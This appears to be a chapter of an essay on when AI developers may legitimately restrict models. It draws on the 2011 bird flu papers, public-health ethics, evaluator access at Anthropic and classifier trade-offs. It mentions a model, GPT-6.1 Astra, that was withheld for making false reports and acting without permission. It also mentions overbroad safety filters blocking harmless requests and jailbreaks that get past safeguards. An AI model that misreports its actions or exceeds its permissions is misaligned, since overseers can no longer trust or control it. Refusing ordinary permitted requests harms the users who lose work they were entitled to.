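A customer who wants to judge Fenn's restriction needs much less information than an attacker does. The success rate, the test conditions and the marginal risk are enough for her, and none of them would let anyone break into a router. A developer can therefore often prove a good deal without revealing much that would help an attacker, but not when the evidence is itself dangerous, as virologists found in 2011.

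### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed nearly 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections. It didn't spread easily from person to person, and scientists disagreed about whether it ever could. Two teams funded by the US government, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do, and this took only a handful of mutations. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

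The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government said it would work on a way to give the full versions to scientists and health officials who needed them. In Bostrom's terms, the board tried to release the idea and hold back the data. It could hardly have held back the idea, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September.

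The board reversed itself on 30 March 2012, after reading revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. It now thought the information in the papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations might help health workers spot a dangerous strain in birds. Fouchier had also made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, though press reports had led many people to think they had. Nobody had found a workable way to send the details only to the right people, partly because of export controls and freedom-of-information law. The papers appeared in May and June.

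This was only a partial victory for openness. A third of the board still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, and one member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce its result. People who had wanted secrecy learned that a journal is a poor place to stop dangerous research, because editors, reviewers and conference audiences have already seen it. The day before the vote, the government issued a policy for reviewing such experiments much earlier. The flu researchers also found that the public would not simply assume their work was beneficial. They had suspended such experiments in January for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

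The board's first plan failed largely because the government had no list of trusted laboratories and no secure way to send them the part the board wanted to withhold from publication. With both in place, the compromise might have worked. The secrecy probably also prolonged the mistake about the ferrets, since few people could read the paper and point out the error.

AI developers can usually publish their evidence more safely than Fouchier could. His paper explained how to make the virus, but a report on what a model can do doesn't give readers the model. Developers face the same problem he did when the evidence consists of the model's most dangerous outputs, such as working attack code, or of the wording that gets a request past its safeguards.

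### Showing part of the evidence

A developer that can't publish everything has several ways to publish something, and they leave outsiders relying on different people.

| Method | What an outsider can know | Whom the outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Summary results | How often the model succeeded, and under what conditions | The developer, for the figures and for what it left out |
| Delayed disclosure after a fix | Only the summary at first, and the details later | The developer, until it publishes |
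| Cryptographic commitment | That a particular report existed by a certain date and has not changed since | The developer, for whether the report is true |
| Independent testing | That somebody else obtained a result, and what it was | The tester, and whoever chose the tester and set the limits on publication |
| Confidential briefing | That certain people have seen the evidence, and perhaps what they concluded | The people who attended, and whoever decided what to show them |

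Delaying publication works well for software flaws, including most of those that Mythos Preview found, because the evidence can be released once the flaws are repaired. It works badly for germs, because a vaccine may never be developed, and evidence promised for release after a fix might then never be published.

Confidential briefings give outsiders the least evidence to judge by, as the June order against Anthropic showed. The bird flu board also met in private, but it published its vote. Outsiders could see that a third of the people who had read Fouchier's paper closely were still worried, and the minority could explain why without repeating the paper's methods. A government that relies on secret evidence could similarly brief people who are known to disagree and let each of them publish a conclusion.

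### How a commitment works

Cryptographic commitments are the least familiar of these methods. Suppose Fenn wants to prove in April that it has a full report on the router flaws, but can't safely publish it until October. It would go about it like this:

1. Fenn writes the report and adds a long string of random characters at the end.
2. It runs the whole file through a hash function, which is a public formula that turns any file into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA‑256, gives 64 characters. Changing one comma in the report produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the file or to make a second file that matches it.
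3. Fenn publishes the fingerprint in April, somewhere it can't later alter the date.
4. In October, when the router makers have repaired the flaws, it publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the file through the same formula and compare the two fingerprints.

The random characters are there to stop an attacker from guessing the file's contents. If the file held only a sentence naming a brand of router and a type of flaw, an attacker could list ten million such sentences, compute their fingerprints in seconds, and see which one matched.

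A match proves only that Fenn had this exact report in April and hasn't rewritten it since. Fenn could still have invented the flaw, though an expert would expose that in October by testing an unrepaired router. Fenn's engineers could also have found the flaw themselves and credited the model. And a company could seal ten contradictory forecasts and later open only the one that came true, so readers should count the fingerprints and expect the company to open all of them by a date it named at the start.

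Commitments are more useful when combined with independent testing. Suppose Fenn claims 300 flaws and publishes a fingerprint of each report. An outside laboratory picks 20 at random, and Fenn shows it those reports in confidence. Fenn can't swap in its best examples, because it sealed every report before it knew which ones the laboratory would choose. If only 80 per cent of the 300 flaws were genuine, the chance that all 20 in the sample were genuine would be about 1 per cent. So if all 20 are genuine, the public has good evidence about all 300 without seeing any of them, provided it trusts the laboratory to tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

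### Anthropic's three delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive announced several delays. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies must slow down enough to develop it safely. Some reports treated the delays as one. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied the six weeks to the release of Anthropic's latest model, though its own quotations from the essay describe something else. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, separated the training delay from the paused releases. There were three measures:

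- Anthropic put off pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next generation. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it went on testing the model and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

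The training delay doesn't take any existing model away from users. Amodei called it a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger, and Scripps News reports that Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computers that better protect its weights from theft. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic may extend the delay.

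Pausing the releases restricts the public. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". That reason concerns harm to others, so the pause isn't paternalistic. The limit on staff counters the complaint that developers exempt themselves from their own restrictions, at least for that model and that period.

Each measure also needs its own evidence, and little of that evidence would help an attacker. Anthropic couldn't safely publish the requests that got past its classifiers, but it could publish how many did, out of how many attempts, and what rate it would accept. For the internal limit, it could report how many staff had access before and after. The date of a training run might be useful to a rival but not to a criminal, and Anthropic has already announced both months.

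### Whether anyone can check the pause

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a software engineer who uses Anthropic's products, asks how anyone outside the company would know that the training delay had happened. It argues that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to begin training. Amodei said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

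The paused releases are only slightly easier to observe. Customers can see that a model isn't on sale, but not whether it is finished and being withheld. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause must have concerned other models or begun later.

Tech Trenches also provides the best evidence that the training delay is real. It reports that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, already said the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The essay argues that Anthropic presented the same fact first as a risk to investors and then as leadership on safety. But it concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and concludes that something was probably delayed. The prospectus partly served as a commitment, because it put the claim on public record five weeks before the essay, though it didn't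 give the original date. It was better than a fingerprint in one respect, since the law punishes companies for lying to investors but not for sealing a false report.

The essay makes a similar complaint about another of Amodei's promises. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides what counts as safety or security work, and that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check that Anthropic keeps to the 14 days or publish a log. This criticism is fair because much research on how models work could both improve safety and help make later models more capable.

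Anthropic's best way to show its evidence safely is to use the embedded evaluators it has already promised. Amodei (2026) made that commitment in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These evaluators are outsiders with continuing access like an employee's, who verify that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei called them the key to making any promise to slow down verifiable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". An embedded evaluator could inspect the computing records and confirm in one sentence that a training run had not begun before January. That sentence would reveal nothing to attackers, and outsiders would no longer have to take Anthropic's word for it.

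### What the evaluators may publish

METR, a non-profit group in California that tests AI models, sent the first evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly dispute a removal as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

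Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish anything. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is at that level, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its opinion of the evidence that would be most dangerous to release. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider rights after the review.

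Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it admits that the parallel is imperfect because Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, while banks don't choose their examiners. It tries to compensate by requiring that evaluators own no stake in the company and don't depend on it for money. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls the original commitment excellent but thinks the AI companies aren't delivering the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide.

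METR's record is some reassurance about its independence, because it has published criticism that an evaluator concerned only with keeping its access to Anthropic could easily have left out. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

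The same month also provided an example of an evaluator that couldn't share much of what it knew. From 12 August to 29 October, METR used internal data and interviews with staff to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

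Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

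Both of his reasons may be true. The first concerns information that would harm only Anthropic's sales, and the second concerns a real information hazard. Outsiders can't tell how much of the evidence was withheld for each reason, because either would lead to the same cuts. METR has read the evidence and could say, for each cut, whether publishing the material would have been dangerous or would only have hurt sales.

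McCandlish also said that this study was separate from the embedded evaluators, and its terms were looser, since Anthropic could remove any non-public information. So it isn't a fair test of the October arrangement. A smaller review suggests that formal rights may matter less than one would think. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, and Anthropic removed nothing. But the review was based only on the company's internal risk report, so the reviewers had seen far fewer secrets. If evaluators get deeper access, Anthropic will have more to remove, and readers will rely more on METR's word than on its evidence.

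In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks evaluators have a valuable role but that people are talking about audits too soon. An accountant can audit a company because there are settled rules for what counts as income, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies also seldom make claims about this that anyone could clearly prove false. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't argue about it, and the methods won't improve.

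Her objection is much stronger for some questions than for others. One honest person with access to the records can establish whether a training run began before January. Deciding whether Anthropic's safety work has advanced far enough for the run to begin requires judgement, and six people in its offices may know no better than anyone else how to measure that progress. Amodei conceded a related point in September, in a line quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, he wrote, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Before January, Anthropic could at least publish the standards its security and alignment work must meet before training starts. An attacker would gain nothing from the list as long as it didn't show which standards the company was still failing.

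## When a restriction for the public's good becomes illegitimate

A company that publishes its standards in advance can still choose bad ones. Health officials have had to think about good standards for much longer than AI developers, because they quarantine travellers, test people for infections and refuse to pay for some treatments. Two sets of conditions from their field are useful for judging an AI restriction. One covers measures that override people's liberty or privacy, and the other covers decisions that leave some patients without care.

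### Five conditions for a public health measure

Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, proposed five conditions for a measure that protects public health at the expense of liberty, privacy or fairness:

- It will probably work (effectiveness).
- Its benefits outweigh what people lose by it (proportionality).
- No less troubling approach would achieve the same goal (necessity).
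- It goes no further than the goal requires (least infringement).
- Officials explain it, whenever possible, to the people it affects (public justification).

A city that wants tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment could offer them incentives or detain them until they are cured. Detention might work, but it isn't necessary if incentives are enough. People who favour detention have to give good reasons for thinking it necessary, though they don't always have to try incentives first. Some of the paper's ten authors thought "necessity" was too strong a word for this requirement.

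New evidence can change whether a measure meets the conditions. Some people called for compulsory HIV tests for pregnant women before doctors had any effective treatment, and Childress and colleagues think those proposals failed all five conditions. Then researchers found that the drug zidovudine could stop a mother from passing the virus to her baby. This made the case for some kind of testing much stronger, and people began to debate whether it should be compulsory for high-risk communities or voluntary for everyone.

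### Four conditions for a fair refusal

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin began with the problem that no health service can pay for everything. Its patients will never all agree on whether to spend the money on a few people who are dying or on many who can't walk without pain. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, argued that it is easier to establish a fair process than to agree on principles. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, give four conditions for such a process:

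- The grounds for each decision are public (publicity).
- The reasons are ones that the people affected can agree are relevant (relevance).
- People can challenge a decision, and the service can revise it when new evidence or arguments appear (appeal and revision).
- Somebody makes sure that the service meets the other three conditions (enforcement).

They add that decisions must not be discriminatory. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which applies the framework to a Ugandan hospital, explains that enforcement can be voluntary or through public regulation.

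*From General Principles to Procedural Values*, which applies the four conditions to digital health, distinguishes between whether a decision is right and whether it is legitimate. Childress and colleagues' first four conditions mostly concern whether a measure is right, while Daniels and Sabin's concern whether the decision was made properly. A developer that honestly overestimates a danger has made a mistake, but its restriction can still be legitimate. The restriction becomes illegitimate if the developer learns of the mistake and keeps the restriction anyway, or prevents anyone from finding the mistake.

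### What carries over to AI

Childress and colleagues wrote mainly about governments. They think private groups often have more freedom to act because they don't have to justify themselves to the whole political community. But these groups must still respect people's liberty and be open about conflicts of interest. Fenn therefore owes the public less justification than the Commerce Department does, except where its own interests are involved. Unlike a health department that closes a restaurant, a developer may gain a good deal by keeping a model from its rivals.

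Public justification is also riskier for AI than for infectious disease, because attackers can read a developer's reports. Childress and colleagues allow officials, in rare cases, to withhold some information temporarily, for example because of national security or because publicity about a cluster of suicides might lead to more. A developer can use that exception for details that would help an attacker, but the exception is temporary and covers only some of the information.

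The main reason for refusing care is that money a hospital spends on one patient can't be spent on the next. This reason applies poorly to AI models, because a biologist who uses a model doesn't take it away from anyone else unless computing capacity is short. A developer therefore usually has to justify a restriction by the danger it prevents rather than by a limited budget.

More people also have a stake in the decision. A health service knows whom it covers, but Fenn's model could affect router owners who have never heard of Fenn. A fair appeal would let those owners argue for a tighter restriction and customers argue for a looser one.

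Reviews also have to come sooner. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months on security tasks, so an annual review could leave a restriction in place long after it stopped protecting anyone.

### Failures that are enough on their own

The two sets of conditions suggest seven ways in which a restriction can fail:

- Nobody has identified the harm it prevents.
- The restrictor withholds evidence that it could safely show.
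- The restrictor hides the restriction from the people it affects.
- It has no effect, because equivalents are available.
- It is broader than the danger requires.
- It has no end date and no appeal.
- The restrictor chooses who gets access to suit itself.

A restriction that prevents no identified harm fails under all four positions examined earlier. Mills allows guardrails only against accidents and violations of rights. Conly, who defends restriction, needs evidence that people are acting against their own aims. Lazar requires a published reason, and there would be none to publish. Raz would find no way in which obeying the restriction helped anyone. The harm need not be certain. OpenAI had little evidence for its worry that people would use GPT‑2 for fake news, but the harm it feared was clear.

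Whoever restricts a model should also be clear about whose harm they want to prevent. Childress and colleagues warn that officials can avoid the problem of paternalism, sometimes in bad faith, by describing nearly every risky choice as involuntary or harmful to others. If the distress of rescue crews counts as harm to others, almost no rule for motorcyclists is paternalistic. Similarly, a developer could restrict a companion chatbot to protect the friends its users no longer see. Childress and colleagues suggest consistency as a safeguard. The developer should ask whether it would restrict its coding assistant for the same reason, since programmers may also neglect their friends.

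A restriction is also illegitimate if it is hidden from the people it affects, though the same restriction might be legitimate if disclosed. A hidden restriction fails Bok's test of publicity. People who want adults to decide for themselves object because users who don't know about a restriction can't look for an alternative, and Pettit would object because they can't contest it.

Defenders of restriction can argue, as Anthropic did about Fable 5's hidden limits, that a visible filter has to block more innocent requests. The principles of least infringement and public justification therefore conflict. Openness should take priority, because an engineer who knows that a model has refused her can use another one.

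Anthropic could still have kept the limit. According to Fortune (2026), the company argued that enforcing its rule through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". This is a sensible reason to use a filter instead of trusting people to obey the terms of service, but it doesn't justify hiding the filter. A developer also doesn't have to publish the exact wording that triggers a block.

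A restriction on a model burdens honest users and protects nobody if attackers can do the same harm just as easily with another model. Mills, who requires guardrails to be proportionate, would reject such a restriction. Most defenders of restriction would too, because they rely on marginal risk. People who read the evidence would see no reason to accept it. Estlund is a partial exception, because in his view a pointless rule made through a proper procedure may still bind people until someone corrects it.

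But a restriction that delays attackers by four months does have an effect, and a rival's model with good safeguards isn't really an equivalent. A developer may also refuse someone who is plainly planning an attack, even if that person could get help elsewhere, just as a locksmith may refuse to help a burglar even if another locksmith would. The developer would need a different reason to refuse everyone.

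When a restriction is too broad, only the part that goes too far is illegitimate. All four positions accept this, though they disagree about how much goes too far. Fable 5's biology filter, which blocked even basic questions, is an example of an overly broad restriction.

When Anthropic announced the model's return in June, it said that it deliberately sets its security classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and that it had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Because of the margin, a user who finds a small gap in the filter will usually get only harmless requests through, not dangerous ones. Blocking some harmless requests is therefore part of the protection, and the developer has to show that it isn't blocking more of them than it needs to.

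### Failures that count against a restriction

Suppose Marlow's model can break into strangers' routers, but Marlow won't publish any of its evidence. Lazar would say that Marlow lacks the standing to restrict the public, and Pettit would add that customers have nothing on which to base a challenge. Quong might suspect that Marlow has a low opinion of its customers. Defenders of restriction would reply that the router owners need protection whether or not Marlow explains itself.

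The defenders are right that Marlow shouldn't be made to release the model. Strangers shouldn't have to suffer break-ins because Marlow is secretive, so the remedy is to make it publish its evidence. Withholding evidence therefore counts against a restriction that protects other people but doesn't defeat it. Soft paternalism is different, because a developer that withholds the evidence can't justify restricting people on the ground that they are uninformed.

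Sometimes a restriction makes it harder to gather evidence about the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that Fable 5's safeguards made it impossible to measure the model's abilities directly. In one outside comparison, Fable passed 22.0 per cent of tests and GPT‑5.5 passed 24.0 per cent, although Anthropic had restricted Fable because of its unusual abilities. Outsiders need results from the model with its safeguards, to see what customers get, and without them, to see the abilities that worry Anthropic. Only Anthropic can give them a version without the safeguards.

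The lack of an end date or an appeal matters most to people who, like Pettit, object to power that nobody can contest. Lazar has the same reason to object, and customers who want to decide for themselves can hardly accept a refusal that no new fact could change. Defenders of restriction can accept regular reviews but may reject a fixed end date. Instructions for making a contagious germ could still be dangerous in thirty years, so a review date seems better than an end date.

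An emergency restriction can go without an appeals process for a few days, but the lack of one becomes more serious with every month, especially if users have no good substitute for the model. That lack is enough on its own to make the restriction illegitimate when someone can show that the reason for it doesn't apply to her and nobody will listen. A vaccine researcher in that position has a claim to access, but she hasn't shown that everyone else should have it.

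Last, a restriction becomes illegitimate when whoever imposes it chooses users to suit their own interests. Howard fears this because it leaves power with a few companies. It would also undermine any public justification based on safety. Defenders of restriction should object too, because excluding a competitor doesn't protect strangers. But a choice that benefits a company can still be a good one. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was one of the partners that received Mythos Preview, but there was a public reason to include it because many other organisations depend on the computers it runs.

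Self-interest therefore counts against a restriction but doesn't make it illegitimate on its own. To find out whether it is decisive, one can apply the restrictor's stated criterion to a partner and a rival who are equally safe and equally able to use the model well. If only the partner gets access, the rival's exclusion isn't for the public's good. Childress and colleagues' demand that similar cases be treated similarly and Daniels and Sabin's rule against discrimination both lead to this test.

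### How many wrongful blocks are too many

Numbers, even invented ones, make proportionality easier to discuss. Suppose people send a model 1,000,000 requests about biology, and 10 of them are malicious. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests, or 9.5 on average. It also wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the other 999,990, or about 20,000 honest requests.

20,000 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 2,105

The classifier is worthwhile only if stopping one malicious request averts, on average, more than 2,100 times the cost of one wrongful block.

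If a wrongful block wastes $5 of somebody's time, stopping a malicious request has to avert about $10,500 of damage on average for the classifier to be worth having. Suppose each malicious request had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage. Stopping one would avert $1 million on average, and the classifier would be well worth having. If the outbreak did $1 billion of damage instead, the average would be only $1,000, and the classifier would do more harm than good. The result depends far more on these estimates than on whether the classifier catches 90 or 95 per cent of malicious requests.

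Only harm that a block actually prevents can justify it. If half of the people it stops get the same help from another model, an attack would have to be twice as harmful to justify the same filter. The harm done by a wrongful block also varies. Fable 5 sends blocked questions to a weaker model, so a student asking about mitochondria may lose nothing, while a gene therapist may lose a week.

Only about one in 2,100 blocked requests is malicious, so a block is also weak evidence that the person who sent the request meant harm. A company that suspended everyone whose request it had blocked would punish honest people almost exclusively.

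In August, Anthropic reported that an update had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in its testing. If wrongful blocks in the example fell by the same share, to 3,000, and the classifier still caught 9.5 malicious requests, the break-even figure would drop to about 316. Outsiders can't do the real calculation from the 85 per cent figure alone, because they would also need to know how many dangerous requests now get through.

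Anthropic reported 60 per cent fewer wrongful blocks in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1. It had improved the filter, but part of the reduction came from narrowing the rule, which now lets the model look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them. Developers may overlook the option of narrowing a rule if they think of wrongful blocks only as a technical problem.

Adding up the harms of a restriction can hide who bears them. Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, objects that Daniels's framework allows cost-effectiveness calculations that sacrifice individuals for the sake of groups. The same objection applies to the classifier. The total is the same whether 20,000 people each lose one answer or 100 researchers each lose 200, but hardly anyone will notice one lost answer, while the researchers may be unable to do their jobs. Unutmaz,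 who couldn't get Fable to answer "hello", was in the same position as those researchers.

### How vetted access changes the sum

Suppose that 90 per cent of the wrongly blocked requests come from biologists whom the developer could vet. If the developer vets them and exempts them from the classifier, wrongful blocks fall from 20,000 to 2,000, and the break-even figure falls from about 2,100 to about 210. If applying for the exemption burdens each of 1,000 biologists as much as five wrongful blocks would, the total burden, including the 2,000 remaining blocks, is equivalent to 7,000 blocks, still far below 20,000.

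Vetting can also let in the wrong person. If one of the 10 malicious requests comes from a vetted biologist, the classifier stops 8.55 on average instead of 9.5. Vetting then spares 18,000 honest requests and lets through an average of 0.95 more malicious ones. That is worthwhile unless the biologist's request would do more than about 19,000 times the harm of a wrongful block. It might, since a trained biologist with a laboratory is much more likely to succeed than an amateur. A developer that vets people therefore has reason to keep records of what they do afterwards.

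*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a scheme of this kind for AI in general. Anyone could use a deliberately limited model anonymously. People would register to use a stronger one, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, for approved purposes and with full logging. The paper also warns against using worry about the strongest systems to justify locking down low-risk ones.

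The vetting scheme spreads the burden more sensibly than one filter for everybody, but it favours people who belong to organisations. A retired virologist or a talented student may be as trustworthy as a university employee but find it much harder to prove. Vetting also makes the ability to appeal more important, because a rejected applicant loses access to more than a single answer.

### Published rules for access

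Kembery and Reed propose that AI companies write a "Responsible Access Policy" setting out how they decide who gets which kind of access to a model. The policy has three essential parts. The company tests what a model can do under different kinds of access, such as chatting with it, retraining it or downloading it. It assesses the skills, resources and aims of different groups of users. And it commits in advance to the conditions under which it will grant or revoke each kind of access for each group.

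The company would put the results in a grid of access types and user groups. Fenn might let security researchers chat with its router model but not download it, and let the public do neither until the router makers had issued fixes. If the evidence about a group was unclear, Fenn could give it closely monitored access for a while to see what happened. Kembery and Reed also want companies to keep reviewing whether to loosen or tighten access, and to consider how to reduce the burden on people who lose it.

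Advance commitments would prevent several of the seven failures. A company that has published its conditions can't easily invent a harm afterwards, and would struggle to explain excluding a rival who meets them. But the proposal requires a safety case before a company grants a kind of access, and no equivalent case before it refuses one. It also gives refused users no way to appeal. Kembery and colleagues go a little further, asking companies to publish their criteria for not releasing a model at all, and governments to consider helping people who lose access.

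Company frameworks set thresholds for danger, such as the Critical level that OpenAI applied to GPT‑6 Astra, but these thresholds don't specify who should get access to a restricted model. In 2024, Kembery and Reed pointed out that OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted.

There may also be little evidence that the promised measures work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed one framework, apparently Nvidia's, that included identity checks for heavy users and limits on how often people could use a model. It gave the framework 0 per cent for proof that its measures for containing a model would be sufficient.

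After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a shared scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

1. how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little work it takes to turn into a real attack;
4. how easily other people could find it.

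A scale like this would have given both sides in June something definite to argue about, and its first point measures marginal risk. But the draft doesn't say what score would justify withdrawing a model. It also does nothing for users who are wrongly blocked. In the same announcement, Anthropic offered security researchers a programme for reporting jailbreaks, but it only promised programmers whose harmless requests it blocked that it would keep refining the filter.

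Anthropic does review its restrictions, as its changes in August and September show, and its access programme for biology admits some researchers. Neither is quite an appeal, because a refused biologist needs someone who didn't make the original decision to look at her case, preferably someone Anthropic doesn't pay.

### Five restrictions compared

The table applies the seven tests to Mythos Preview, Fable 5's hidden limits, the government's June order, GPT‑6.1 Astra and GPT‑4o. For GPT‑4o, it covers two actions by OpenAI, switching messages to another model in September 2025 and retiring GPT‑4o in February 2026. "Not known" marks a gap in the public record.

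| Test | Mythos Preview | Fable 5's hidden limits | June order | GPT‑6.1 Astra | GPT‑4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an identified harm? | Yes, attacks on widely used software | Yes, but speculative: faster progress by less careful rivals | Yes, but accounts differ on which one | Yes, false reports and acting without permission | Switch: yes, users in crisis. Retirement: OpenAI cited low use |
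| Did the restrictor show evidence it safely could? | Much of it by May, but no comparison with older scanners | Some, but little on how much Fable would help a rival | No, only a spoken account to Anthropic | It gave reasons but no test results | It gave estimates of distress. Whether GPT‑4o caused any: not known |
| Did those affected know? | Yes | No, until the protest | Yes | Yes | Switch: often not. Retirement: yes, two weeks ahead |
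| Did it have an effect, given the equivalents? | Yes, a delay that varied with the type of attack | Not known | Probably none on the reported weakness. On Chinese access: not known | Yes, it kept a faulty product from customers | Not known |
| Was it narrow enough? | It covered the whole model, though more partners joined later | Narrow in overall traffic, but not for AI researchers | No, everyone lost both models | Probably. Whether a supervised trial was possible: not known | Switch: no, it caught ordinary conversations. Retirement: no, it covered everyone |
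| Was there an end date or appeal? | No date. Appeal for refused organisations: not known | Neither, but protest changed it in two days | No clear date or appeal. Ended after 18 days of talks | A successor came after seven weeks | Retirement: permanent |
| Did the choice of users serve the restrictor? | Partly. Full criteria: not known | Yes, Anthropic's own researchers were exempt | It singled out foreigners, for reasons that remain unclear | No outside users to choose | No selection, though lawsuits gave OpenAI a motive |
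| Result | Legitimate at first, and weaker as rivals caught up | Illegitimate while hidden | Defensible for a few days at most | Legitimate, with too little evidence | Switch: legitimate only in a crisis. Retirement: a business decision |

Counting the failures in each column would be misleading because they aren't equally serious. The hidden limits meet several of the tests of legitimacy at least in part, but concealment alone makes them illegitimate. GPT‑6.1 Astra's missing test results are a fault, but they aren't enough to make the decision illegitimate, since it placed little burden on customers.

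The June order is the hardest to judge because its effectiveness, the most important consideration, depends on which reason the government had. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could reproduce the attack demonstration in Amazon's report. An American export order against Anthropic doesn't restrict that model, so the order had little effect if officials were worried about the demonstration. It may have had some effect if they were worried about a Chinese group's access to Mythos. Urgency could excuse the government for leaving its reason unclear for a weekend, but not into a second week.

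Whether removing GPT‑4o was legitimate depends largely on what the model meant to the person who lost it. Childress and colleagues disagree about some cases of hard paternalism, but they agree that it is easier to justify when it prevents a serious risk and doesn't threaten anything central to the person's values. Moving a man in a manic episode to a more careful model for an evening meets both conditions. Taking GPT‑4o away from a housebound woman who had talked to it every day for a year might have met neither, and OpenAI had no evidence that losing it would do her any good.
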